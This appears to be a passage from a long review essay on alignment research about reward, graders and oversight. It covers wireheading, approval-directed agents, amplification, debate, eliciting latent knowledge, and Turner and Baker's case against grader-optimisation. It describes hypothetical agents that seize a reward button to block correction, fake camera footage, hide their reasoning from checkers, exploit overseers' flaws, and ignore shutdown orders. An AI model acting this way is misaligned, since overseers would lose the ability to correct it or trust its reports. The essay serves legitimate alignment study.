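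Cohen also explains why designers cannot simply tell such an agent to make the world better. The agent's program selects actions by predicted reward and has no obvious place for a written instruction. Language models now act on written instructions, but they learned to do so through training, and whether that training also led them to pursue reward is disputed. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including agents that consider only the near future and agents that imitate people, and raise concerns about each.

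Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges the assumption that training produces an agent that plans to maximise reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In his main example, an AI learns to put rubbish in a bin, and a person presses a reward button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later, the AI learns what the button does and considers pressing it. According to Turner, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened any thoughts about getting reward.

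One objection is that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, yet organisms don't aim only at that. If reward arrives exactly when rubbish goes in the bin, training selects just as strongly for putting rubbish in the bin as for pursuing reward. Another objection is that some learning algorithms are mathematically proven to end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent could do. If they applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would inevitably cross the world to get it.

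Turner adds that an AI that values clearing up rubbish could foresee that pressing the button would make it care more about the button and less about rubbish, and so would decide not to press it. The same reasoning keeps a present-utility agent from tampering, but in that case a designer builds the reasoning in. Turner's AI would reason this way because of values it picked up in training, provided it can predict how the button would change them.

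Both accounts begin from the fact that reward and the intended task coincide in training. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that already chooses its actions by the reward it expects, so it has a reason to find out where the reward comes from. Turner considers an AI that chooses by features of the task and so has no such reason. He agrees that AIXI would wirehead but says that, as far as he knows, no real training process produces systems that approach AIXI as they become more capable. A robust grader will not prevent wireheading if Cohen and colleagues are right about the agents that training produces. If Turner is right, wireheading is unlikely, and a grader can be useful in training without being robust.

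Turner acknowledges limits to his case. If an agent already thinks about reward when it acts, training can strengthen those thoughts until reward becomes its goal. An agent that happens to press the button early in training will be more likely to press it again, so he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the consequences. He also expects capable agents to value reward to some degree, though not as their main aim. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly without giving it a separate model of the world to plan with. Such a method could still produce a reward-seeking agent, because the network could itself learn to predict reward and plan for it.

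The essay also left open how a language model's earlier training on text would change the argument. Such a model is trained on text about reward before it receives any, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reward could then strengthen. Neither work tested its claims on trained systems, and most of the relevant experiments on language models date from 2024 or later.

An agent may also have reasons other than reward to seize the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the AI would probably want control of the button so that nobody could change its values in ways it would not endorse. He described this as seeking power rather than reward. The agent in the grid behaves similarly when it steers around the user to go on gathering rocks. If an AI with slightly wrong values took the button, its trainers would lose the means of correcting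 those values.

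## Attempts to build a grader that withstands optimisation, 2014–2026

If designers can't rely on training to produce an agent that ignores its score, they need a grader that a capable agent cannot fool. Much of the work on building one began with Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

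Because the overseer rates actions, nobody has to write down a goal that will stay right for the whole future. Christiano expected mistakes in this design to do less harm than mistakes in a goal. An overseer who rates actions carelessly gets a careless agent, which he can notice and fix, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. The drawback is that the agent acts only on ideas that look good to both it and the overseer, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of its decisions. Christiano proposed starting with simple agents and simple overseers and making both more capable together.

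The rating scale also matters. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and thinks the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates results, giving 1 to a safe crossing, 0.995 to a detour and 0 to a collapse, the agent takes the detour, because crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99.

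An agent that searches for highly rated actions may also find some that the overseer rates highly only because he misunderstands them. Christiano suggested making the agent's internal steps approval-directed too, so that it would search for ways to mislead the overseer only if he would approve of that search. Christiano wrote in *In defense of maximization* that he would prefer systems that don't use their ingenuity to exploit their users, but did not consider the problem a deal-breaker.

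### What the overseer has to know

In 2016 Christiano asked how to score an agent's behaviour so that the highest-scoring behaviour is also good. He called this the reward engineering problem, a name he took from Daniel Dewey. He assumed that a second agent, smarter than the first and with good judgement, could do the scoring. The obvious method is for this overseer to estimate how good each action is, which works if the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows.

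Let $U$ be the true value of an action, $I_A$ what the agent knows and $I_B$ what the overseer knows. The overseer's rating is $B = E[U \mid I_B]$. If $I_B$ includes everything in $I_A$, and both reason from the same prior, then

$$E[B \mid I_A] = E\big[\,E[U \mid I_B]\,\big|\,I_A\big] = E[U \mid I_A]$$

The agent can't expect the overseer to overrate any action, so its best way to get a high rating is to choose the action it thinks is best. Smith and Winkler's correction removes disappointment for a similar reason.

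An agent usually knows more than its overseer about its own actions, even if the overseer is smarter. Christiano's example is an agent that must draw an original picture but instead copies an existing one with some changes. The agent needs to look at only one picture to do this, while an overseer would have to compare the result with every existing picture to detect it. Suppose the agent could draw an original worth 6, or make a copy that would be worth 9 if it were original but is really worth 0. An overseer who gives every picture a 5 per cent chance of being a copy rates the original 5.7 and the copy 8.55, so the agent submits the copy even though it knows the picture is not original.

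*Informed oversight* describes a similar case with Sudoku. The agent fills in part of a puzzle, and the overseer wants the digits to belong to some complete solution. The agent can solve the whole puzzle and submit only a few digits, but the overseer may have to solve it too to check them.

Christiano's remedy was to let the overseer see how the agent chose its action. This is easy if the agent visibly looks at one painting while drawing, and much harder if it has memorised the painting in its parameters. Designers could train the agent to explain itself, but this conflicts with training it to earn high ratings, because an honest explanation will sometimes lower its rating. A commenter on this line of work added that training can strengthen a way of thinking that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement, even if the agent never thinks about deceiving anyone. An overseer who checked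 the agent's reasoning only for deceptive intentions would then miss the problem.

Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate, all set out in 2018, use AI systems to give a human overseer the knowledge she lacks.

### Amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) have a model learn from a person who works with several copies of it. To answer a question, the person asks the copies a series of subquestions and combines their answers. A second model learns to imitate her, so that it and the copies can together answer many more questions without taking up her time. The first model then learns to give these combined answers directly, and its improved copies produce better combined answers in the next round.

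At first the model answers at random and the person works more or less alone. Once the model has learned to answer simple questions, she can break slightly harder ones into simple pieces, and so on. Christiano and colleagues used the combined system to supply example answers, but expected it to supply a reward in many important applications. The grader would then contain several copies of the actor, so it should have more knowledge to draw on than any single copy.

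The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of a model does better than a single copy. For example, she might ask one copy to estimate the cost of a proposed transit system, another to work out how well it would serve different groups and a third to look for risks, and then decide for herself how much each of these matters. The improvement can be small, since a combined system that is only 10 per cent better still gives the model something to learn from.

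The experiments used five computational puzzles. In one, a fixed rule moves each of up to 64 items to a new position, and the model must find where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. The system breaks up the question of where an item is after 32 applications by first finding where it is after 16, then finding where another 16 move it from there. The model learned the puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to break up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers.

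However, a hand-written algorithm took the person's place in these experiments, so they don't show whether people can break up real questions this way. Errors can also compound. If the model is right 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, an answer that depends on two of its earlier answers is right about 96 per cent of the time. After five such doublings, accuracy would be 52 per cent unless training removed some errors along the way.

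### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes keeping a person as the judge and training AI assistants to help her. She first trains a simple agent with a reward model based on her own feedback. That agent then helps her evaluate a second, more capable agent, which later helps her evaluate a third.

Suppose a user wants an agent that writes fantasy novels, but reading every draft would take too long. Assistants can summarise the plot, follow how the characters develop and check the grammar. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, so she can train the assistants first.

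The method assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The assistants must also evaluate everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the ending makes sense, training may change endings in any way that raises the rest of the score.

Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next. They described exploitation of the reward model as possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. In an earlier experiment with Atari games, which they reproduce, researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. Collecting feedback throughout training lets people correct the reward model's errors as the agent finds them, but only if they recognise what the agent is doing.

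### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

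Irving and colleagues show how debate could work for counting prime numbers. Suppose a system called Alice claims there are 19 primes from 0 to 63, when there are actually 18. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half where her count is wrong. She then splits that half in the same way, and the debate continues until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How Alice splits it | Half that Bob challenges |
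|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 primes | 11 in 0–31, 8 in 32–63 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 in 32–47, 4 in 48–63 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 1 in 48–55, 3 in 56–63 | 56–63 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 1 in 56–59, 2 in 60–63 | 60–63 |
| 60–63 | 2 | 1 in 60–61, 1 in 62–63 | 62–63 |
| 62–63 | 1 | 0 at 62, 1 at 63 | 63 |

The judge sees that 63 is 7 × 9 and rules against Alice. The judge has checked six additions and one number, without counting the primes herself. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but Bob would have found it the same way. If Alice had claimed 18 and split the range truthfully, Bob would have had nothing to challenge. About thirty rounds would settle the count of primes up to a billion, but Bob must be able to count them to know which half to challenge.

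Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, to describe what this adds. Let $H(q,x,y) = 1$ if the judge accepts answer $x$ to question $q$ after hearing reply $y$. In a two-step debate, Alice can win if

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

She needs an answer that the judge will accept no matter how Bob replies. A judge who can only check an answer can supervise problems whose solutions are quick to verify, a class called NP. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play and enough rounds, an equally limited judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger.

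The proof lets the designer choose a suitable judge for each problem, whereas a human judge may make errors that a debater can exploit. Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a small neural network as the judge. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of the digits from six randomly chosen pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time, or 74.4 per cent if the dishonest program didn't have to name its false digit in advance.

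Debate greatly reduced the judge's errors overall, but most of the lies that still succeeded argued for an 8 or a 9, whereas with random pixels the mistakes were spread across the digits. The programs could reveal only pixels with some ink in them, so the honest one couldn't show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. The dishonest program found this weakness by searching for a lie that would work, as the argument for a robust grader implies it would.

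Irving and colleagues list further worries. A judge may refuse to give up a false belief. Some questions depend on weighing many pieces of evidence, but a debate follows one line of argument. During training, two systems might become honest and, because they no longer encounter lies, lose the ability to spot them. A new dishonest system could then beat them easily.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested debates between people. The debaters argued in ordinary language and supported their claims with quotations from material the judges had limited access to. The judges could join the discussion, and gave probabilities for the answers so that they could express doubt when a debate had taught them little. The paper argues that debate would be useful even if it couldn't settle every question, provided debaters could not make judges confidently wrong. This is a weaker requirement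 than always giving the right answer the highest score.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

All of these schemes depend on AI systems to tell people what they can't see for themselves. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system to do this honestly. Their example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery.

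The AI includes a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Because the grader scores only the footage, it gives a high score to a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. But to predict the footage correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the swap or the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the AI to report such facts.

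Hibbard had proposed scoring an agent's model of the world, so that the agent would gain nothing by covering its camera. In a neural network, though, no one knows in advance where the model represents an object such as a diamond on a pedestal. ARC considered adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Trainers can teach it with simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones.

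Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. If trainers use 10,000 simple questions and label them all correctly, both reporters get every answer right. When the AI later fakes what the camera shows in a way that no person could detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

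Labelling mistakes make things worse because they lead training to favour the human simulator. If people got 50 of the 10,000 labels wrong, a perfect human simulator would match every label, including the mistakes, while a direct translator would match only 99.5 per cent.

More cameras would make tampering harder for the AI that guards the diamond, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that did not depend on adding sensors and would work even in the worst case. One researcher proposed a training strategy, and another tried to describe a plausible situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. A single such situation counted as a failure, even if it was unlikely. ARC later returned to the problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, again looking for a way to distinguish cases where the diamond stays in the vault from cases where it only appears to.

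### The True Name argument

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a powerful optimiser's target needs a mathematical formulation that doesn't break down under strong optimisation. *Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation* (2022) calls such a formulation the "True Name" of the thing it describes.

Suppose a designer wants a system's output to reveal nothing about a secret number, and trains the system to keep the correlation between them at zero. The system could still leak information. If the secret is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the output is its square, the correlation is zero, but the output reveals whether the secret is 0. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and is zero only if one reveals nothing about the other. Here it is about 0.92 bits, so a test for zero mutual information would detect the leak.

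A commenter objected that no one can confirm that two things share exactly zero information. Wentworth wrote in the same discussion that "Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation". Let $u$ be the true value of a plan and $\hat u$ the grader's score, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on any plan. If $\hat x$ is the plan with the highest score and $x^*$ the plan that is really best, then

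$$u(\hat x) \;\ge\; \hat u(\hat x) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat u(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

If the grader is never wrong by more than 5 diamonds and the best plan makes 100, the system picks a plan that makes at least 90, however many plans it searches. There is no such guarantee if the grader is exact on every ordinary plan but overrates a warehouse of glass by 10,000 diamonds. The grader can therefore make small errors on every plan, as long as it makes no large ones on plans the system might search.

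This defines a robust grader more precisely but doesn't provide one. No one has found such a formulation of human values. People who look for one soon find that they first need to formulate more basic ideas, such as goals, optimisation and abstraction.

### Whether evaluating is easier than generating

Leike and colleagues support their assumption with examples from computing. Finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are like this. Leike and colleagues accept that judging a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as working it out, but they argue that a user can ask for an explanation and judge that instead. The copied picture and the partly filled Sudoku are also exceptions.

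Turner objected in 2022 that evaluation isn't easier if the generator knows how the evaluator works and designs its plans to exploit that. The round-trip example doesn't answer this objection, because a program that checks the trip makes no exploitable errors, whereas a person reading a business plan or a reward model scoring an essay does.

The reply is that a grader only has to be good enough, at each stage of training, that the actor at that stage can't exploit it. The designers then improve the grader before they improve the actor further. This is much less demanding than scoring every conceivable plan correctly, and limiting how hard the actor optimises would make the grader's task easier still. Plesner and colleagues' success with an inexpensive judge is consistent with this, but the models they trained were far less capable than the actors Turner worries about.

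Turner rejected this reply. He suspected that even a human-level grader would not withstand a human-level actor that knew what the grader was looking for and wanted only a high rating. He saw no reason why making both smarter would help.

Debate is the best answer to this because it adds an opponent as capable as the actor and rewards that opponent for exposing tricks. The judge no longer has to find the trick herself, but she must recognise it when the opponent points it out. That is plausible for a false count of primes, but less so for an argument whose flaw she can't understand or a trick that distorts her judgement of the objection. Turner also noted that a system that checks plans for exploits could itself have exploitable flaws.

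Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, would use these methods for a different purpose, to instil good values in a system during training. In either role, an early failure could spread to later rounds. A model that has learned to fool its grader may become an assistant in the next round, and a person who relies on it to judge a more capable model may have no other way to notice the failure.

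## The argument against agents that pursue a grader's verdict, 2022

Debate, amplification and the other methods of the previous section try to make graders harder to fool. Turner and Garrett Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, argue that designers should instead avoid building agents that need such a grader. Their target is grader-optimisation, in which a high score from a grader is the main or only thing an agent pursues. If $G(p)$ is the grader's score for plan $p$, such an agent tries to find

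$$\arg\max_p\, G(p)$$

which is the plan with the highest score of all. The argument runs as follows:

1. The actor's main or only aim is a high score from the grader.
2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. If the actor has $b$ options at each of $h$ steps, there are $b^h$ plans, and one more step multiplies that number by $b$.
3. For any grader that people can build, some of these plans are adversarial inputs, which trigger an error and so score higher than any good plan.
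4. A capable enough actor can find such plans.
5. The actor will therefore look for an adversarial input and carry it out in preference to a good plan.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. Turner and Baker support it by describing three ways to score a plan for making diamonds and a way to exploit each.

| How the plan gets its score | What could exploit it |
|---|---|
| People with greatly enhanced abilities think about it for 5,000 years and write down how many diamonds it would produce | A long series of actions that impairs their thinking, so that they stop early and write down a huge number |
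| A model predicts the world in 100 years, and a formula counts the diamonds | A plan that makes diamonds exist only around the time of the count, or one whose results the model gets badly wrong |
| The agent's own learned concept of a diamond responds to the predicted outcome | A plan to make objects that trigger the concept more strongly than diamonds do |

In the last case, the agent judges plans by its own concept of a diamond. If it searches every possible plan for the one that activates that concept most strongly, the concept becomes an exploitable grader. Turner and Baker therefore object to this kind of search as well as to pursuing someone else's verdict.

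A large number of plans makes exploits likely but doesn't prove that they exist. One reader pointed out that a grader could give 1 to chewing gum on a chair in one exact way and 0 to everything else, and no plan could fool it. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), his second attempt to explain the argument, Turner accepted this and narrowed his claim. He argued that nobody knows how to design an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan in the real world and, by doing so, achieves what its designers wanted in a way they couldn't have specified themselves. He also accepted that perfectly robust graders may exist in theory, but he was about 95 per cent confident that people will not train one that is secure against an actor as smart as the grader, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. Both figures are his personal judgement.

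### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner and Baker illustrate the argument with a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She wants him to take his education seriously and can choose what he cares about. One version of the son, evaluation-child, cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. The other, value-child, cares about working hard and behaving well.

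Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother. He uses it to work out how she would rate the work and the behaviour in each plan for the day, then adds the two ratings and picks the plan with the highest total. Value-child discards a plan if he foresees that he won't work hard. At first both boys study, and the mother relaxes.

Then evaluation-child learns that she has a crush on his gym teacher. His model of her mistakenly rates a plan a little higher if it keeps him near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. Once he is far cleverer, he studies the model as if it were a computer program. He might find that it returns 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, if he writes a certain string of runes on a blackboard and tilts his head by 63 degrees, and make that his plan. Value-child grows just as clever, but he uses his intelligence to work hard and to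 keep his values from drifting.

The mother gave evaluation-child exactly the aim she chose, so the failure isn't one of inner alignment. Both boys have the same mother, with the same flaws in her judgement, but only evaluation-child has a reason to look for those flaws. Turner also compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He expects both to make diamonds even if they become superintelligent, despite their different values, but he does not expect an AI that wants high evaluations of its diamond-making to make any.

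The story assumes that value-child has the right values. When a commenter asked how the mother would instil them, Turner replied that some people care about hard work for its own sake, so such minds are possible. That is enough to compare the two kinds of mind, but it doesn't show that anyone can train an AI to be like value-child.

### What counts as grader-optimisation

Turner and Baker clarify that their argument concerns what a trained agent wants, not the use of a grader in training. They also don't assume that the grader is a physical device. Protecting such a device from tampering would not help, because the agent is looking for errors in the rating rule itself.

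An agent can compare plans without being a grader-optimiser. If Turner thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is using an evaluation to choose. He would be a grader-optimiser only if his sole goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

Turner describes how value-child might plan on his first day at school with his new values. His friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about it in math class and learn less. Because he cares about working hard, this prediction leads him to identify the conversation as the cause and look for a way out of it. He asks another boy about a homework problem and walks away. He might rate this plan highly if asked, but he did not choose it to get a high rating.

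By this standard, Turner rejects approval-directed agents if they have a wide range of actions. He also rejects amplification if the trained agent is meant to be motivated by the overseer's ratings. An approval-directed agent rates single actions, which are far fewer than whole plans. Turner accepts that the danger is mild if the agent has only a few options, but he expects serious exploits if one action can be a three-paragraph text. He does not object to an AI that works out which program a wise and altruistic group of designers would recommend, runs it and then shuts itself off.

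### The non-adversarial principle and simple goals

Turner and Baker also object that a grader-optimising design works against itself, because the actor tries to trick the grader while the grader tries to resist. They cite the non-adversarial principle that "we should not be constructing a computation that is trying to hurt us". Even if the safeguards hold, this conflict wastes computing power. In a comparison they quote, nobody who builds a toaster adds a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast.

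This is a good reason to prefer another design if one is available at a similar cost, but some useful designs depend on conflict. In debate, for example, two systems try to defeat each other so that a judge can learn from the contest. The principle also doesn't give the actor itself a reason to stop. One commenter said that evaluation-child would not see the chalk runes as a flaw in his mother's judgement. He would study them further if they reliably produced what he wanted.

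Turner and Baker argue that much of the difficulty of robust grading comes from grader-optimisation, which adds a lot of difficulty whatever the goal. If robust grading were hard because human values are complicated, it should be much easier for simple goals, such as making diamonds, petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry or playing noughts and crosses. Yet they expect a superintelligent actor that can plan over the real world to fool the grader in every one of these cases.

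Turner applies the same reasoning to Wentworth's search for True Names. If an AI optimises a person's evaluation of whether it has picked five flowers, some plans would make the person report success without any flowers, even though the person knows what a flower is.

This is convincing for human graders, because a trick that impairs someone's judgement works equally well whether the question is about strawberries or justice. It is less convincing for a grader that can check the result mechanically. Persuasion does not work on a program that reads a finished game of noughts and crosses, although an actor with access to the computer might alter the record of the game. Turner and Baker ran no tests, so the list supports their diagnosis but does not prove it.

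### Fixes that Turner rejects

Turner and Baker consider several ways to rescue the design. One is to improve the actor and the grader together. They reject this because they doubt that a grader can withstand an actor of its own level at any stage.

FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model that scores or checks it if it has an incentive to do so or understands its own situation, and less likely if its goal is largely independent of the helper's output. This supports Turner and Baker's emphasis on motivation, since a grader-optimiser has the strongest possible incentive. But FAR AI adds that the risk also depends on the main system's ability, including the computing power it has for developing an exploit. Designers have some control over that, and in the best case amplification might let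 them steer the search away from adversarial inputs. Turner and Baker are right that making the grader smarter isn't enough, but they don't show that an actor will always manage to exploit it.

Another fix is to penalise the actor for thinking about the grader's weaknesses. Turner and Baker answer that overseers may be unable to read the actor's thoughts, and that the part of the system that checks for exploits could have weaknesses of its own. Suppose $C(p)$ measures how suspicious the reasoning behind plan $p$ looks, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The actor then maximises

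$$G(p) - \lambda\, C(p)$$

which is a new grader with its own errors. An actor that wants a high total gains by hiding its reasoning from the checker as well as by fooling the original grader. The penalty may make exploits rarer or harder to find, so it can be a useful extra safeguard, but the designers still need the combination to be robust.

Satisficing means accepting any plan whose score passes a threshold. Turner and Baker object that a random choice among the passing plans may still pick a disastrous one, such as building a hostile AI that persuades the grader. The fewer specific steps an outcome requires, the more plans lead to it. Suppose plans have 100 steps with ten options at each. If a good outcome requires 60 specific steps and the other 40 don't matter, 10<sup>40</sup> plans lead to it. If building the hostile AI requires only 40 specific steps, 10<sup>60</sup> plans lead to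 it, and a random draw from the two groups combined will almost always pick one of these. Capping all scores at 1 might let some good plans tie for first place, but Turner and Baker think many bad plans would tie with them.

The objection is strong against a satisficer that draws uniformly from every possible series of actions. But another satisficer could consider ordinary proposals one at a time and stop at the first that passes. It would meet a hostile plan only as often as its source of proposals produced one, so most of the safety would come from that source.

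A quantiliser draws at random from the top-scoring share of some base distribution of plans. Turner and Baker ask which distribution to use, where to set the cut-off, and whether any cut-off would work if the base made every plan equally likely. These are fair questions, but they don't refute quantilising. A base of plans that people might plausibly produce would avoid the problem with uniform draws.

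Turner's own defence of ordinary planning relies on something similar. He expects a realistic agent to consider only a few plans, most of them free of large errors. One commenter on the essay described a system that favours familiar kinds of plan and then selects among them by score. Another replied that this reinvents quantilising, which trades capability for safety and still needs a trustworthy source of plans. If Turner can assume such a source for value-child, he can't dismiss quantilising just because it needs one.

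A commenter also suggested using several independently trained graders and choosing plans that all of them rate highly. Turner replied that the actor would still be trying to trick each of them. Independent graders help against chance errors because they seldom make the same mistake about an ordinary plan, but they help less against an actor that searches for a plan they all get wrong.

### Whether useful AI can do without the search

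One commenter, apparently Paul Christiano, objected that powerful AI systems will probably need to search for good plans. People may design them to search, for instance by generating several plans and picking the best, or the systems may learn to search during training. He knew of no algorithm that could safely replace planning, so he thought researchers had to find a way to make planning safe. Refusing to build planning into systems would be enough only if learned planning didn't cause the same problems, and if either planning wasn't useful or everyone agreed not to use it.

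Turner replied that he accepted planning but wanted to avoid making a grader's output the agent's goal, since this forces designers to make the grader robust across an exponentially large space of plans. He admitted that he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without its risks, and that a value-child with bad values would be deadly. His reply answers the charge that he rejects planning, but doesn't settle how much an agent can search before errors in its own values begin to matter.

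The same commenter thought Turner was mixing up two graders. One exists in the world, where the actor can manipulate it, and the other is a procedure in the agent's head for choosing plans. The commenter accepted that an agent could fool the second kind, but did not see why this should be more likely in open-ended tasks or lead to dangerous actions. Turner replied that he meant the second kind, and argued that more can happen in the real world than in a computer game such as Dota 2, so more plans could exploit a particular judge's fears and desires.

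That explains why exploits would be more common in open-ended tasks, but not why they would be dangerous. Writing runes on a blackboard, for example, is useless but harmless. In a footnote, Turner and Baker describe a dangerous case, in which evaluation-child considers launching a superintelligent program from the school's computers. To rate this plan, his model of his mother has to predict what the program would do, and he has designed the program to persuade her. The imagined program persuades the imagined mother, the plan gets an enormous rating, and evaluation-child launches the real program. He would have to predict a superintelligence's arguments in detail, so the case shows that the danger is conceivable for extremely capable agents, but not that it is typical.

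Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, expected an AI that looks for the highest-scoring plan to beat a rival developer's AI that doesn't but is otherwise equal. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that searches every plan must consider the ideas most likely to mislead it and spend effort resisting them, while a sensible agent would avoid considering most of those ideas. Another commenter argued that an agent deciding whether to choose plans by searching all of them would foresee a plan that fools its own evaluation, and would choose another method.

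This reasoning works for an agent that wants diamonds, because it would get fewer diamonds if its evaluation were fooled, but not for evaluation-child, who loses nothing by fooling his model of his mother. The reply also addresses only a search of every plan, which no real system can carry out. A competitor could gain from searching somewhat more widely than its rivals without searching every plan.

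Some participants thought uncertainty about the distant future would favour a softer rule, which usually picks better options but does not always pick the best. Wei Dai doubted this would remove the danger. Under a common version, the chance of picking an option is proportional to $e^{u}$, where $u$ is its estimated utility. If a system's flawed utility function assigns 20 more utility to ignoring a shutdown order than to obeying it, the system obeys only about once in 500 million.

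Sampling a plan can give very different results from searching for the highest-scoring one. One commenter imagined asking GPT-3, an early large language model, for a 600-token essay praising a company (a token is a word or part of a word). Sampling from the model would probably give a reasonable essay. He expected a search for the highest-scoring text to return something like the word "good" repeated 600 times.

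### Dangerous ideas without an adversary

Wei Dai also asked whether an agent that ignores most plans still picks the best of those that remain. He noted that people consider few plans, yet they fall for scams, join cults and invent harmful ideologies. Turner answered that he usually considers at most three plans, and that the likelihood of meeting an adversarial plan matters more than the mere possibility. He added that most scams and cults involve other people who design ideas to win followers. Wei Dai replied that many harmful ideologies come from people who sincerely try to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought, but maintained that a grader-optimiser would still be much worse because it deliberately looks for them.

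Wei Dai then pointed out that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does. If one plan in 10,000 is an exploit, an agent that considers three plans has a 0.03 per cent chance of encountering one. If it makes a million decisions and considers three plans for each, it will encounter about 300. The agent may recognise some of them, and many may do little harm, but good intentions don't stop it from encountering them. Turner accepts that value-child can be fooled, for example by someone who controls what he sees and wants him to work less. He claims that value-child doesn't go looking for such inputs, which lowers the risk by an amount that nobody in the exchange measured.

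Wei Dai repeated Daniel Kokotajlo's analogy with grant-makers who fund charitable projects in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They receive many proposals, some designed to mislead them, and strengthen their evaluations in response, and nobody thinks the enterprise is doomed. Turner replied that grant-makers have to live in a world that already contains people who want status and power. Someone designing a system from scratch would be foolish to add applicants who want only a high rating, especially if those applicants might become clever enough to write out the grant-makers' decision procedure.

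Turner's reply is a good reason not to create such applicants deliberately. The analogy still shows that an exploitable grader can be useful when the applicants are roughly as capable as the grant-makers and most also have other aims. Developers may also be in the grant-makers' position if training unintentionally produces systems that pursue high scores.

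## The proposal to instil values that need not be robust, 2022

Turner's case against agents that seek a grader's approval left open how an agent like value-child could avoid being misled by errors in its own judgement. At the end of November 2022 he answered with three claims. A value can be imperfect and still work. An agent uses its values to guide its search for plans, without looking for the plan that maximises those values. And an agent that can think about its own thinking will avoid ideas that would trigger errors in its values.

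### Imperfect values

Turner uses "value", or "shard", to mean an influence on decisions that is active in certain situations. If a boy values doing well at school, in many situations something in his brain makes him more likely to choose plans that lead to learning, good grades and the respect of his classmates.

Turner's main example is a liking for candy. He supposes that it consists of a few thousand small rules, which tens of thousands of rewarding experiences have built up over a lifetime. Three of them might be:

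- If candy is in the centre of view, grab it.
- If hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6 and the current plan could lead to candy, make getting candy a subgoal.
- If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

A person who lost the third rule would still like candy. She would probably still like it if many of the rules disappeared, or if some became stronger, weaker or active at a different level of hunger. But if every rule referred to flowers instead of candy, she would eat flowers when she was hungry. If the rules were active only in situations she never encountered, she would eat little candy.

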